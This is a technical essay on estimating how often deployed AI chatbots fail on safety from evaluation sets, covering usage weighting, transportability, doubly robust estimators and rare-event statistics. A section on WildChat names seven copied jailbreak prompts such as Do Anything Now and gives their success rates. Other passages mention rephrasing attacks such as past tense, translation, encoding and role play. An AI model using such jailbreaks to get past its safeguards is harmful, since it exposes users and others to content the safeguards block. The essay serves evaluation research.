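### Levels are harder to transport than differences

A failure rate is a *level*, the average outcome under one treatment. A treatment effect compares two levels. Transporting a level requires adjusting for every feature that predicts the outcome and is distributed differently in the two populations. Transporting an effect requires adjusting only for effect modifiers, and a feature can strongly predict the outcome without modifying the effect.

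Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020) formally state the weaker requirement in *Improving trial generalizability using observational studies*. If people with the same features have the same average *effect* inside and outside the trial, researchers can work out the average effect in the target population, even if outcomes under each treatment differ between the two groups. Huitfeldt and colleagues add that the choice of effect measure matters, because a feature may modify the difference between two risks but not their ratio, or vice versa.

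Suppose three models respond to messages from people in emotional distress. Some users state the danger openly and others only hint at it, but the developer's categories ignore this distinction. Hints make up 80% of the evaluation prompts and 10% of the real messages.

| | Open | Hinted | Evaluation | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 10% | 8.4% | 2.8% |
| Model B | 1% | 9% | 7.4% | 1.8% |
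| Model C | 1% | 5% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| A minus B | 1 point | 1 point | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |
| A minus C | 1 point | 5 points | 4.2 points | 1.4 points |
| C divided by A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The evaluation overstates every model's failure rate at least threefold. It still gives the correct difference between A and B, because hints add 8 points to both models' failure rates. It gives the wrong difference between A and C but the correct ratio, because C fails half as often as A on both kinds of message. A developer could rely on this evaluation to find out which model is safest, but not to publish a failure rate.

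A developer who knows one model's failure rate in deployment can still use a transported effect to estimate another's. Huitfeldt and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the risk without treatment in the target population by the risk ratio from the study. Suppose model A is already in use, and a random sample of its logged replies has a failure rate of 2.8%. Multiplying that rate by 0.5, the evaluation's ratio of C to A, gives the correct rate of 1.4% for model C, even though C's failure rate in the evaluation was 4.2%. For model B, subtracting the 1.0-point difference between A and B gives the correct rate of 1.8%.

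This depends on choosing the right scale. Subtracting the evaluation's difference for model C would give a failure rate of −1.4%, and multiplying by the ratio for model B would give 2.5% instead of 1.8%. Huitfeldt and colleagues favour the ratio for treatments that reduce the risk of a bad outcome, provided the treatment never causes that outcome. A filter that blocks half of all bad replies might meet this condition, but a new model probably won't, because it usually fixes some failures and introduces others. The developer can check whether the difference or the ratio is more stable across the categories it records, but the more stable one may still vary with features the developer hasn't recorded.

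### Weighted usage data and small trials

The target data often come from a survey that deliberately samples some groups more heavily than others. Ackerman and colleagues show that the researcher must multiply the transport weights by the survey weights in this case. In their example, the population has 500 people over 40 and 500 younger people, the survey has 200 and 300, and the trial has 100 and 50. Weighting the trial to match the survey gives older participants a weight of 200/100 = 2 and younger ones 300/50 = 6. The estimated effect is then 3.2, which is correct for the survey sample but not for the population. Multiplying by the survey weights of 5/2 and 5/3 gives weights of 5 and 10, and the correct population effect of 3.

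In one set of simulations, ignoring the survey weights sometimes produced a larger bias than not transporting the result at all. But ignoring the weights made no substantial difference when the same researchers transported the results of a trial of diet and exercise advice to US adults with raised blood pressure, so the size of the problem depends on the survey.

The error from ignoring design weights could be very large for AI traffic, because safety teams sample risky conversations heavily. Someone who used the earlier log sample to measure usage without its weights would conclude that half of all traffic is risky, although the classifier had flagged only 1% of it.

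The size of the trial matters too. Ling and colleagues cite a simulation study in which no estimator performed satisfactorily when the trial made up 2% of a target population of fewer than 30,000 people, or fewer than 600 participants. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* reports better results at the same ratio, with about 200 participants in a cohort of 10,000. The true effect was about 1, and the trial alone overstated it by 0.89 on average. Averaging a regression model's predicted outcomes over the target population removed the bias, and the resulting estimates had a standard deviation of 0.29. Inverse-odds weighting removed most of the bias, but its estimates had a standard deviation of 1.16, larger than the effect. These simulations used models of the correct form, which researchers cannot count on with real data. Doubly robust methods, which *Doubly-Robust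 LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adapts to AI graders, relax that requirement.

When the weights depend only on categories, the size of the evaluation set relative to the log doesn't in itself affect the estimate or its precision. A set of 2,000 prompts is 0.2% of a million requests, and if the log doubled with the same usage shares, both would stay the same. The number of prompts in the heavily weighted categories matters much more. In the running example, another 200 everyday prompts would add far more precision than another 2,000 hazardous ones.

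## Whether evaluation prompts resemble real prompts of the same category

Adding everyday prompts brings the developer's estimate closer to the true rate only if exchangeability holds within the category, and it doesn't help with kinds of request that violate positivity. Both assumptions are about text, so a developer can at least compare the evaluation prompts with real ones.

### Refusal rates multiplied by prevalence

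The plainest published attempt at usage weighting is still the one by Yu and colleagues, who combined AIR 2024 refusal rates with WildChat prevalences. Their appendix gives these figures for Claude 3 Haiku:

| Category | Not refused | Prevalence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 0.12% |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1.15% |

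(The paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and the results of the last two rows. The 900 and 150 failures per 100,000 queries that follow from its printed inputs should therefore be 1,150 for sexual content and 120 for violence.)

The four products add up to 1.28%, and sexual content accounts for 90% of that. The calculation preserves the ranking of models within a category, because the same prevalence multiplies every model's rate, but it can change the ranking on the total, contrary to what Yu and colleagues write. On AIR 2024 as a whole, Claude 3 Opus refuses 84.4% of prompts and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 refuses 70.9%. Opus also refuses more often in three of the four categories above. In the fourth, sexual content, Opus fails to refuse 31.2% of prompts and Llama 19.8%, so the weighted totals are 2.0% for Opus and 1.4% for Llama. Which model looks safer therefore depends on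 how common sexual requests are in WildChat and on whether the benchmark's sexual prompts resemble them.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built WildChat by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. *WildChat* describes the resulting million conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024. The prevalences are the shares that OpenAI's Moderation tool, an automatic classifier, flagged in each category. The breakdown by category doesn't show whether these are shares of messages or of conversations. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the tool flagged 6.05% of user messages and that 88.51% of those were sexual. That puts sexual content at 5.35% of user messages, compared with 5.93% in the breakdown. Using 5.35% would lower Haiku's product for sexual content from 1.15% to 1.04%.

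The choice of classifier matters more. A second tool, Detoxify, flagged 8.12% of user messages as toxic, but both tools flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were in fact toxic. The true share could therefore be close to the 10.46% that at least one tool flagged.

The 1.15% figure is Claude 3 Haiku's failure rate per query only if five assumptions hold. The prevalence must be a share of queries, and WildChat's users must ask for sexual content as often as Claude's users do. The classifier and the benchmark must define the category in the same way. Every reply that isn't a refusal must count as a failure. Finally, the model must fail as often on the messages the classifier flagged as on the benchmark's prompts.

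It is doubtful that the requirement about users is met. WildChat required no account, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that this anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make elsewhere. In two other public collections of chats, the Moderation tool flagged 3.08% of user messages in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT. A developer with its own logs can solve this problem by measuring how common such requests are in them.

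Using one's own logs doesn't help with the last two requirements. A classifier flags a message for its content, regardless of what the user wants done with it. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, 61.9% of opening messages asked for help with creative or other writing, so some of the flagged messages are presumably scenes from stories. Few people would call it a failure if a model continued a fight scene instead of refusing. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample, but their figures do show, as they intended, that even rough prevalences change how benchmark results are interpreted.

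WildChat includes the chatbot's replies, which makes a crude check possible. Two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo handled 71% of the conversations, and Yu and colleagues list AIR 2024 refusal rates for both. Weighting those rates by the four prevalences predicts that the two versions would fail to refuse harmful requests in 3.3% and 3.8% of queries. The Moderation tool flagged 5.18% of the chatbot's replies, Detoxify flagged 3.91%, and 2.50% were flagged by both. The predicted and observed rates have the same order of magnitude. But a flagged reply is not quite the same as a missing refusal, and the observed rate varies twofold with the choice of classifier, so the check could detect only a gross failure of exchangeability.

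### How far apart the texts are

Comparing the prompts themselves seems a more direct test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the user queries. On measures that compare whole collections, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the user queries. A developer who replaced one benchmark with the other could therefore get a different failure rate for nominally the same category.

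This distance doesn't show that weighting would fail. The benchmarks contain only harmful requests and the chats contain everything, so some of the distance comes from the difference in topic mix, which weighting corrects. Any collection on a single topic, such as recipes, would be more similar to itself than to general chat. A test of exchangeability would compare the benchmarks' harmful requests with users' harmful requests on the same subjects. If the Moderation tool's 3.08% applies to these queries, only about 280 of the 9,089 would count as harmful, spread over every kind of harm.

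Textual distance is also an imperfect guide to differences in failure rates. Real messages contain typing errors and half-finished sentences that a tester's prompts lack, but these may not affect whether the model fails. Other small changes of form can have a large effect. The paper cites attacks that get past models by taking a request they would refuse and rephrasing it in the past tense, translating it, encoding it or presenting it as role play. The subject stays the same, so a category defined by subject would group prompts with very different failure rates.

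The paper's logical point is that without an assumption linking evaluation prompts to real requests, even a perfect evaluation score puts no upper limit on the failure rate in traffic. This doesn't depend on any measure of distance. Suppose a model fails on all requests with a certain feature and no others, and that 0.1% of evaluation prompts and 90% of real requests have that feature. Its failure rate is 0.1% in the evaluation and 90% in use.

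The benchmarks may still resemble what attackers send, but nobody has published a large collection of real attack traffic to compare them with. The paper describes building such a collection as more urgent than making the benchmarks bigger. For usage weighting, this means outsiders cannot check exchangeability in the category where people worry about it most.

### Broad categories and empty cells

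If prompts within a category differ too much, dividing the category is the obvious remedy. Data on jailbreaks from WildChat show that a broad category can hide differences between prompts. Zhao and colleagues searched for seven well-known jailbreak prompts that users had copied from the internet, and counted an attempt as successful if either of two classifiers flagged the reply.

| Jailbreak prompt | Uses | Success rate |
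|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 61.8% |
| Do Anything Now | 2,337 | 15.8% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 68.3% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 65.9% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 60.8% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 38.4% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 71.2% |

Across all 9,845 uses, the success rate was 52%. A tester who used only Do Anything Now, probably the most famous of the seven prompts, to represent the category would have measured 16%, and knowing exactly how common jailbreaks are would not have corrected that. Testing all seven prompts equally often would have given 55%, which is close only because the less common prompts happen to have success rates similar to those of the common ones.

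Dividing categories by more features quickly increases the share of traffic with no matching evaluation prompts. English accounts for 53% of the turns in WildChat, and only 39% of turns open a conversation. If language and position in the conversation are roughly independent, an evaluation set of only English opening messages covers about a fifth of the traffic. Dividing categories by both features would then leave about 79% of the traffic in cells with no prompts. Ignoring both features avoids these empty cells, but requires the developer to assume that a model fails as often on a Russian request in the middle of a long conversation as on an English opening message.

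Writing more prompts has limited benefit. Four subjects, the 68 languages that Zhao and colleagues identified, and a division between opening and later turns make 544 cells. A set of 2,000 prompts would have an average of fewer than four prompts per cell, and would still not account for length, role play or the user's apparent purpose. Sparse cells also make the estimate erratic. If one kind of everyday request made up a fifth of everyday traffic but only two of the evaluation prompts, a single failure on either prompt would add 9 percentage points to the weighted rate.

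### Weighting text without fixed categories

A statistician can describe each prompt by a list of numbers, instead of sorting prompts into cells, and fit a model that pools information across similar prompts. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* does this for human ratings of chatbot replies. It uses rated conversations from a source population to estimate the average rating in a target population, where the conversations are available but have no ratings. In a safety evaluation, the source would be the evaluation set, the target a sample of traffic, and the rating a grade of 0 or 1.

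1. **Describe the text.** An embedding model converts each prompt and reply into a long list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A second program compresses the list to 15 numbers. These numbers and the rater's characteristics, such as age and education, form the features $x$.
2. **Predict the outcome.** A model trained on the rated conversations learns to predict the rating $y$ from $x$. It also uses a rating from a language model, which the researchers instruct to answer as a person with the rater's characteristics would. The prediction is $\hat\mu(x)$.
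3. **Estimate the density ratio.** A small neural network learns the weight $\hat w(x)$, which says how much more common conversations like $x$ are in the target than in the source.
4. **Combine them.** The estimate averages the predictions over the target and then adds a correction from the source, where the true ratings show how far the predictions were off.

With $m$ requests from the traffic and $n$ evaluation prompts, the result is

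$$\hat R_{DR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{traffic}} \hat\mu(x_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{evaluation}} \hat w(x_j)\,\big(y_j - \hat\mu(x_j)\big).$$

If every weight were 1, this would be the prediction-powered estimator, which assumes that the graded replies come from the same population as the rest.

Step 3 is the hard part for text. The usual approach trains a classifier to tell source from target and converts its probabilities into odds. If the classifier is 99% sure that a text comes from the target, the weight is proportional to 99, and a classifier that separates the two perfectly would produce infinite weights. Raters who leave before finishing add a second estimated probability to divide by, which multiplies the errors. The researchers avoid both divisions by choosing the weights that minimise

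$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{evaluation}} w(x_j)^2 \;-\; \frac{2}{m}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{traffic}} w(x_i),$$

where the first sum includes only completed ratings. Applying this to plain categories with complete grades shows why it works. A category with share $v_h$ of the evaluation and $W_h$ of the traffic contributes $v_h w_h^2 - 2W_h w_h$, which is smallest at $w_h = W_h/v_h$. In the running example, the weights are 9, 0.4, 0.06 and 0.005, the same as in ordinary usage weighting.

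The estimator is *doubly robust* because the correction can repair a bad outcome model and a good outcome model makes bad weights harmless. Suppose the model predicts that everyday requests fail 1% of the time, instead of the 0.5% found in the evaluation, and is right about the other categories. Averaging its predictions over the traffic gives 1.19%. Everyday prompts are 10% of the evaluation set, have a weight of 9, and fail 0.5 points less often than predicted, so the correction is

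$$0.10 \times 9 \times (-0.5) = -0.45 \text{ percentage points},$$

and the estimate returns to 0.74%. If the predictions had been right, the prediction errors would have averaged zero in each category, and any weights that depend only on the category would have given 0.74%. If both are wrong, with a weight of 6 instead of 9, the estimate is 0.89%. The remaining error of 0.15 points is the product of the two mistakes and the category's share of the evaluation, $0.10 \times 3 \times 0.5$, so it shrinks quickly if either model improves.

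### How well this has worked

The researchers tested the estimator on one artificial dataset and two built from the real conversations in PRISM and DICES. In PRISM, the source conversations came from people asked to discuss controversial subjects, and the target conversations had no set subject. Ratings from GPT-5 stood in for human ratings of helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 100. In DICES, people rated the safety of conversations on a scale from 1 to 4. The source conversations involved one type of harm and the target conversations several. The researchers varied how much the source and target differed, how many raters dropped out and how good the language model's ratings were, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table gives the average share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value.

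| Method | Artificial | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighting alone | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Outcome model alone | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| PPI++ | 3% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubly robust, usual weights | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, direct weights | 100% | 93% | 86% |

Weighting alone did worse than no weighting on both datasets, which should worry anyone who plans to reweight text. On PRISM, the weighted estimate was off by 25.5 points on average, compared with 1.3 for the unweighted average. On DICES, the errors were 0.17 points with weighting and 0.10 without. This may be partly because the researchers divided the weighted total by the number of rated conversations, as the Horvitz-Thompson estimator does. If the learned weights average 0.7 instead of 1, a true mean rating of 80 is then estimated as 56. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as the Hájek estimator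 does, would avoid this error. Ordinary usage weighting also avoids it because the usage shares add up to 1.

The doubly robust intervals were reliable when source and target differed moderately, but not across the whole range tested. They also needed good automatic ratings. With simulated ratings, the intervals reached nominal coverage on PRISM and DICES only when the correlation with human ratings was at least 0.65. On DICES, ratings from real language models had correlations between 0.23 (GPT-4o mini) and 0.43 (GPT-5), although several of these models gave coverage comparable to that of simulated ratings with a correlation of 0.6.

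All of this assumes what the paper calls *no concept drift*: people with the same characteristics would rate the same content alike in evaluation and deployment. The experiments were set up in ways that made this nearly true. For example, GPT-5 rated both halves of PRISM under the same instructions. The experiments therefore show how well the method corrects for a different mix of content, but not whether real evaluation prompts and real requests with the same features fail equally often. In the running example, if users' everyday requests actually fail 0.05% of the time, the true overall rate is 0.34%, but the doubly robust estimate would still be 0.74%.

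The assumption also has to hold for the features the method uses, which are 15 numbers that contain much less information than the full text. The researchers chose 15 because more dimensions added little information about the ratings or about which population a conversation came from, and their results were stable with 12 or more. An average helpfulness rating probably varies smoothly with subject and tone, but refusals may not. An embedding could easily place a past-tense request close to the same request in the present tense, even if the model refuses only one of them.

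Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed a similar estimator in *Beyond the Training Distribution* to assess medical prediction models before a new hospital uses them. They note that data from before deployment cannot be used to test exchangeability directly, but can be used to partly test whether every kind of patient has some chance of a recorded outcome. A developer can likewise count the requests that have no counterpart in the evaluation set.

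### How wrong could 0.74% be?

An assumption that the data can't test can still be relaxed by a stated amount. Suppose the developer in the running example finds that 3% of its traffic consists of requests unlike any of its prompts, such as messages in languages that no tester speaks. The other 97% has the usual mix and a weighted failure rate of 0.74%. Without any assumption about the missing 3%, its failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate is between

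$$0.97 \times 0.74\% + 0.03 \times 0\% = 0.72\%$$

and

$$0.97 \times 0.74\% + 0.03 \times 100\% = 3.72\%.$$

More prompts of the existing kinds would not narrow this range, because its width equals the share of traffic that the evaluation leaves out. A small gap in coverage can therefore matter more than everything the evaluation measured. The developer can narrow the range by making a disputable assumption. For example, if the missing requests fail no more often than the hazardous prompts, which fail 20% of the time, the upper limit drops to 1.32%.

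Violations of exchangeability require a different calculation. In *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018) propose one for cases where a trial recorded an important feature but the data on the target population did not. As an example, they apply the result of an HIV drug trial to people diagnosed with HIV in the United States, for whom they had only demographic data. The researcher chooses a plausible range for the missing feature's average in the target population, then recalculates and reports the result at each end. When little is known about that average, they advise choosing a wide range so that readers can apply their own knowledge.

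A developer could treat the difficulty of everyday requests this way. Suppose its testers have labelled each everyday prompt as simple or tricky, with the same failure rates as before (0.02% and 0.62%), but nobody knows the share $t$ of tricky requests in the traffic. The other three categories contribute 0.29 points, so the overall rate is

$$0.29\% + 0.90 \times (0.02\% + t \times 0.60\%).$$

If $t$ is between 5% and 50%, the rate is between 0.34% and 0.58%. The 0.74% from the evaluation corresponds to $t = 80\%$, the proportion of the testers' prompts that were tricky. The developer needs only the labels to report this range, and readers can see from it that the number to ask for is $t$.

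Often nobody can name the feature that distinguishes real requests from evaluation prompts. The developer can then vary the assumed failure rate directly. The table shows how the overall rate changes if one category at a time fails ten times less or ten times more often in use than in the evaluation. OpenAI uses the same factor of ten to correct its fairness test.

| Category | Evaluation rate | Overall rate if ten times lower | Overall rate if ten times higher |
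|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 0.5% | 0.34% | 4.8% |
| Health | 2% | 0.60% | 2.2% |
| Emotional distress | 5% | 0.66% | 1.6% |
| Hazardous | 20% | 0.70% | 0.90% |

(Hazardous requests cannot fail more than 100% of the time, so their upper limit is a fivefold increase.)

Everyday requests produce by far the widest range, from about 0.34% to 4.8%, because they make up 90% of the traffic. If 3% of the traffic also has no evaluation prompts, the range widens to 0.32% to 7.6%. None of these ranges allows for sampling error, which Nguyen and colleagues include by calculating confidence limits at each end of the range.

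The two ends are not equally plausible. Testers usually look for prompts on which models fail, so everyday requests are probably easier than test prompts. But testers can also miss things that make ordinary use harder, such as long conversations or attached documents, and a developer that has never graded such requests cannot rule this out.

The same calculation can show how much higher a failure rate would have to be in deployment than in the evaluation to change a decision. Suppose the developer has promised to keep the overall failure rate below 1%. It would break that promise if the model failed on 0.79% of everyday requests, only 1.6 times the rate in the evaluation. Complying with every hazardous request would not break the promise, because those requests add at most 0.2 percentage points to the overall rate.

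## Rare harms: extreme weights, zero counts and grader errors

If real requests fail at the same rates as evaluation prompts in every category, the weighted estimate is unbiased. But the developer has only one set of prompts, and the estimate from that set may be far from the true rate.

### Where the variance comes from

Zuev (2013), in *Stratified Random Sampling*, gives the variance of an estimate that combines separate random samples from each category. When each outcome is a pass or a failure and the samples are a tiny part of the traffic, the variance is

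$$\text{Var}(\hat{R}) \approx \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{p_h(1-p_h)}{n_h},$$

where $p_h$ is the failure rate in category $h$ and $n_h$ the number of prompts. Everyday requests contribute $0.9^2 \times 0.005 \times 0.995 / 200 = 0.0000201$ in the running example, and the other three categories together add 0.0000003. The square root of the total is the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error. It is 0.45 percentage points, on an estimate of 0.74%.

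| Category | Prompts | Share of the variance | Prompts under the best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 200 | 98.3% | 1,599 |
| Health | 400 | 1.5% | 282 |
| Emotional distress | 600 | 0.1% | 99 |
| Hazardous | 800 | 0.004% | 20 |

A simple random sample of 2,000 real requests would have a standard error of 0.19 points. The developer could match that by adding 1,000 everyday prompts to its set. Extra hazardous prompts add little precision because the formula squares their usage share of 0.2%.

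Statisticians often summarise this loss with a formula by Leslie Kish that needs only the weights. As WeightIt's *Compute effective sample size of weighted sample* states it, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

With weights of 9, 0.4, 0.06 and 0.005 for the four categories, this gives $2{,}000^2/16{,}266 \approx 246$. The 2,000 prompts would give an estimate about as precise as one from 246 randomly sampled requests.

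That is too pessimistic here. Valliant, in *Kish design effect*, notes that the measure assumes the same variance in every category. Everyday requests have by far the largest weight but the smallest variance, since nearly all of them pass. The variance formula gives an effective sample size of 358. Spencer (2000), in *An Approximate Design Effect for Unequal Weighting*, points out that Kish's approximation also assumes the weights are unrelated to the outcome, in which case an unweighted estimate would do at least as well. Kish's formula is still useful as a warning before the test, when the developer knows the weights but has no results.

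The last column of the table shows *Neyman allocation*, which divides a fixed number of prompts so as to minimise the variance:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}}{\sum_j W_j\sqrt{p_j(1-p_j)}}.$$

It reduces the standard error to 0.18 points, only slightly lower than with a simple random sample. It would also leave only 20 hazardous prompts, which would raise the standard error of the hazardous failure rate from 1.4 to 8.9 points. An evaluation set designed to estimate the overall rate therefore has too few hazardous prompts for studying weapons requests, and a developer who needs to do both should plan two samples.

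Neyman allocation also requires the developer to know in advance how much outcomes vary in each category. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested using automatic scores to estimate that variation. Their largest test used 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, and people judged whether the evidence supported each answer. The researchers sorted each system's 1,000 answers into ten groups by score, then compared distributing 250 human labels in proportion to group size with giving more labels to groups where the scores implied more variation.

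The second method lowered the mean squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the top group's scores were close to 1, which implied that almost every answer was supported, so the method cut that group's labels from 25 to five. People judged only 77% of the group's answers to be supported. A classifier that is too confident about everyday requests could mislead a safety team in the same way. Liu and colleagues recommend starting by allocating labels in proportion to group size.

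### Zero, one or two failures

The everyday category can only produce a whole number of failures, and each one adds 0.45 points to the estimate. The possible results are therefore spread less smoothly than a standard error of 0.45 points suggests. The table shows the possible results if the true everyday rate is 0.5% and the other categories give the same results as before.

| Everyday failures in 200 | Probability | Weighted estimate | Usual 95% interval |
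|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.29% | 0.18% to 0.40% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.74% | −0.15% to 1.63% |
| 2 | 18% | 1.19% | −0.06% to 2.44% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 1.64% or more | |

The dangerous case is the top row, where no everyday prompt fails. The usual formula then sets that category's variance to zero, which makes the interval very narrow. More than a third of the time, the developer would report a low failure rate with an interval that excludes the true rate of 0.74%.

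Yi Liu's *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* describes this problem at YouTube, which estimates how many of its videos break each of its rules. In an artificial example with 1,000 sampled videos, the standard error was 40% too small on average when the low-risk group contained no violations. On data built to resemble YouTube's, the usual intervals performed poorly until the sample reached about 100,000 videos. YouTube uses *stratified Wilson intervals* instead, which in effect add a few imaginary observations to each group so that a zero count doesn't imply certainty.

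A simpler safeguard is the *rule of three*. If $n$ independent prompts produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$, because a model with that rate would pass all $n$ prompts only 5% of the time. If 200 everyday prompts produce no failures, the failure rate on everyday prompts could still be 1.5%, and the overall rate could be as high as 1.6%.

### The circus elephants

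The statistician Debabrata Basu invented a story to show how useless an unbiased estimator can be (Basu 1971, *The Circus Example*). A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but is willing to weigh only one. Records from three years ago show that an elephant named Sambo was of average weight, and the trainer says he still is. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

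The circus statistician objects that this isn't unbiased, since nobody drew Sambo at random. They compromise by giving Sambo a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the others 1/4,900. The draw picks Sambo, as the owner wanted, but the Horvitz-Thompson estimate divides Sambo's weight by 99/100, so the estimated weight of the whole herd is barely more than Sambo's own. Had they drawn Jumbo, the biggest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

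The estimator is still unbiased. If every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, the estimate is 4.04 tonnes 99% of the time and 19,600 tonnes 1% of the time. This averages out to the correct total of 200 tonnes, although neither estimate is close to it.

An evaluation can behave like this when failures are rare in a heavily weighted category. Suppose everyday requests fail once in 10,000 times and so contribute 0.009 points to the overall rate. With 200 prompts, the developer would find no failures 98% of the time and estimate a contribution of zero. In the other 2% of cases, it would almost always find one failure and estimate 0.45 points, which is 50 times too high.

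*Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) recounts Jaroslav Hájek's reply, which was to use the old records in the estimate. The statistician would multiply the herd's total weight three years ago by the ratio of the weighed elephant's new weight to its old one. If Jumbo has grown from 6 to 6.3 tonnes and the herd used to weigh 200 tonnes, the estimate is a sensible 210 tonnes. In AI evaluations, an automatic grader's verdicts on the whole log can serve the same purpose as the old records, as they do in prediction-powered inference.

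Dividing by the sum of the weights would also correct the circus estimate, giving the owner's figure of 50 times the measured weight. It doesn't help with the everyday prompts, because their weights already add up to the right total. Their estimate jumps because the failures are rare.

### Over-sampling on purpose

Basu's sampling plan fails because the selection probabilities are unrelated to the elephants' weights. If each elephant's chance of selection were proportional to its old weight, dividing the selected elephant's current weight by that chance would give roughly the right total, whichever elephant was selected. Pinterest's sampling by risk score relies on the same principle, and it gains precision only if the score predicts violations.

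Over-sampling with a weak score made the estimate from the earlier log sample less precise. A classifier had flagged about half the replies in that sample. The estimate of 0.75% had a standard error of 0.17 points, compared with 0.14 for a simple random sample of the same size (3,980 replies). The score was weak because the classifier flagged only about 1,500 of the estimated 7,500 failures in the log. If it had flagged 90% of them, the same design would have had a standard error of 0.06 points, equivalent to a simple random sample of about 19,000 replies.

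Even with a good score, over-sampling should be moderate. Yi Liu shows that the variance is lowest when a video's chance of selection, relative to its share of views or uploads, is proportional to the square root of its probability of being a violation. A video that is 1,600 times as likely to break the rules should have only 40 times the chance of selection. For YouTube, over-sampling more than tripled the number of violations in the sample. Together with averaging by score group, it narrowed the confidence interval by more than 30%, about as much as doubling a uniform sample would.

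The score has to come from past data. If a low-risk group has contained no violations so far, its estimated risk is zero, and a sampler that follows the formula will never select from it again. That violates the requirement that every inclusion probability be above zero. It also lets people evade detection by uploading more of whatever the classifier misses. Drawing part of the sample without regard to the score fixes this. If that part is 20% of the sample, no selected video can have more than five times the weight it would have in a uniform sample.

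The largest gains come from simulated driving. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tested a self-driving system in traffic modelled on records of real driving. A crash occurred in only 1.58 of every 10 million tests, each covering 400 metres of highway. They therefore trained the surrounding cars to make dangerous moves at selected moments, and weighted each crash by its *likelihood ratio*:

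$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{probability of these moves in ordinary traffic}}{\text{probability of these moves in the test}}.$$

Crashes became about 20,000 times as common, occurring in 0.32% of tests, so each counted on average as one twenty-thousandth of a crash. The weighted crash rate agreed with the rate from ordinary simulated traffic. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The choice of moves still mattered, since one alternative way of training the cars made the test underestimate the crash rate.

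A chatbot developer can do the same when sampling from a log, but not when testers write hostile prompts, because the numerator of the weight is then unknown.

### What a clean result can show

Many safety tests of dangerous capabilities end with no failures at all. Kaur, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change anyone's mind. Suppose a model is either risky, with failure rate $p$, or acceptable, with a lower rate $rp$. If $n$ independent prompts produce no failures, the odds that the model is the risky kind change by the factor

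$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

To bring that factor down to a chosen threshold $\tau$, the test needs

$$n \;\geq\; \frac{\ln \tau}{\ln\left[(1-p)/(1-rp)\right]} \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln \tau}{p\,(1-r)}.$$

For example, suppose the risky rate is 0.1%, the acceptable rate is 0.05%, and the goal is a tenfold reduction in the odds that the model is risky, so $\tau = 0.1$. The approximation gives $2.303/0.0005 \approx 4{,}605$ prompts, and the exact formula gives 4,602. A perfect score on AdvBench's 520 prompts would multiply the odds by only 0.77, which would lower a 50% probability that the model is risky to 43%.

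The same benchmark is informative about more common failures. If a risky model fails on 1% of prompts, a perfect score on 520 prompts lowers a 50% belief that the model is risky to 7%. Even one failure would count in the model's favour, because we would expect a risky model to fail about five times.

The required number of prompts grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure. For a failure that happens once in ten million conversations:

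| Aim | Conversations |
|---|---|
| An even chance of seeing at least one failure | 6.9 million |
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one | 30 million |
| A tenfold reduction in the odds, with $r = 0.5$ | 46 million |
| An estimate within about 20% of the true rate | 1 billion |

The last row uses Yi Liu's rule of thumb that such precision requires about 100 failures. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have ten of these failures daily. A test of 2,000 conversations would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding one.

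Usage shares can greatly reduce the number of conversations needed, under the strong assumption that the failure can occur only in hazardous requests. If those are 0.2% of traffic, an overall rate of one in ten million is one in 20,000 among hazardous requests, and a random sample of 60,000 such requests with no failures would be enough to put the 95% upper limit at that rate. But this calculation doesn't cover failures in the other 99.8% of traffic, where a user may have disguised a weapons question as homework. Setting a 95% upper limit of one in ten million on those failures would again take about 30 million conversations.

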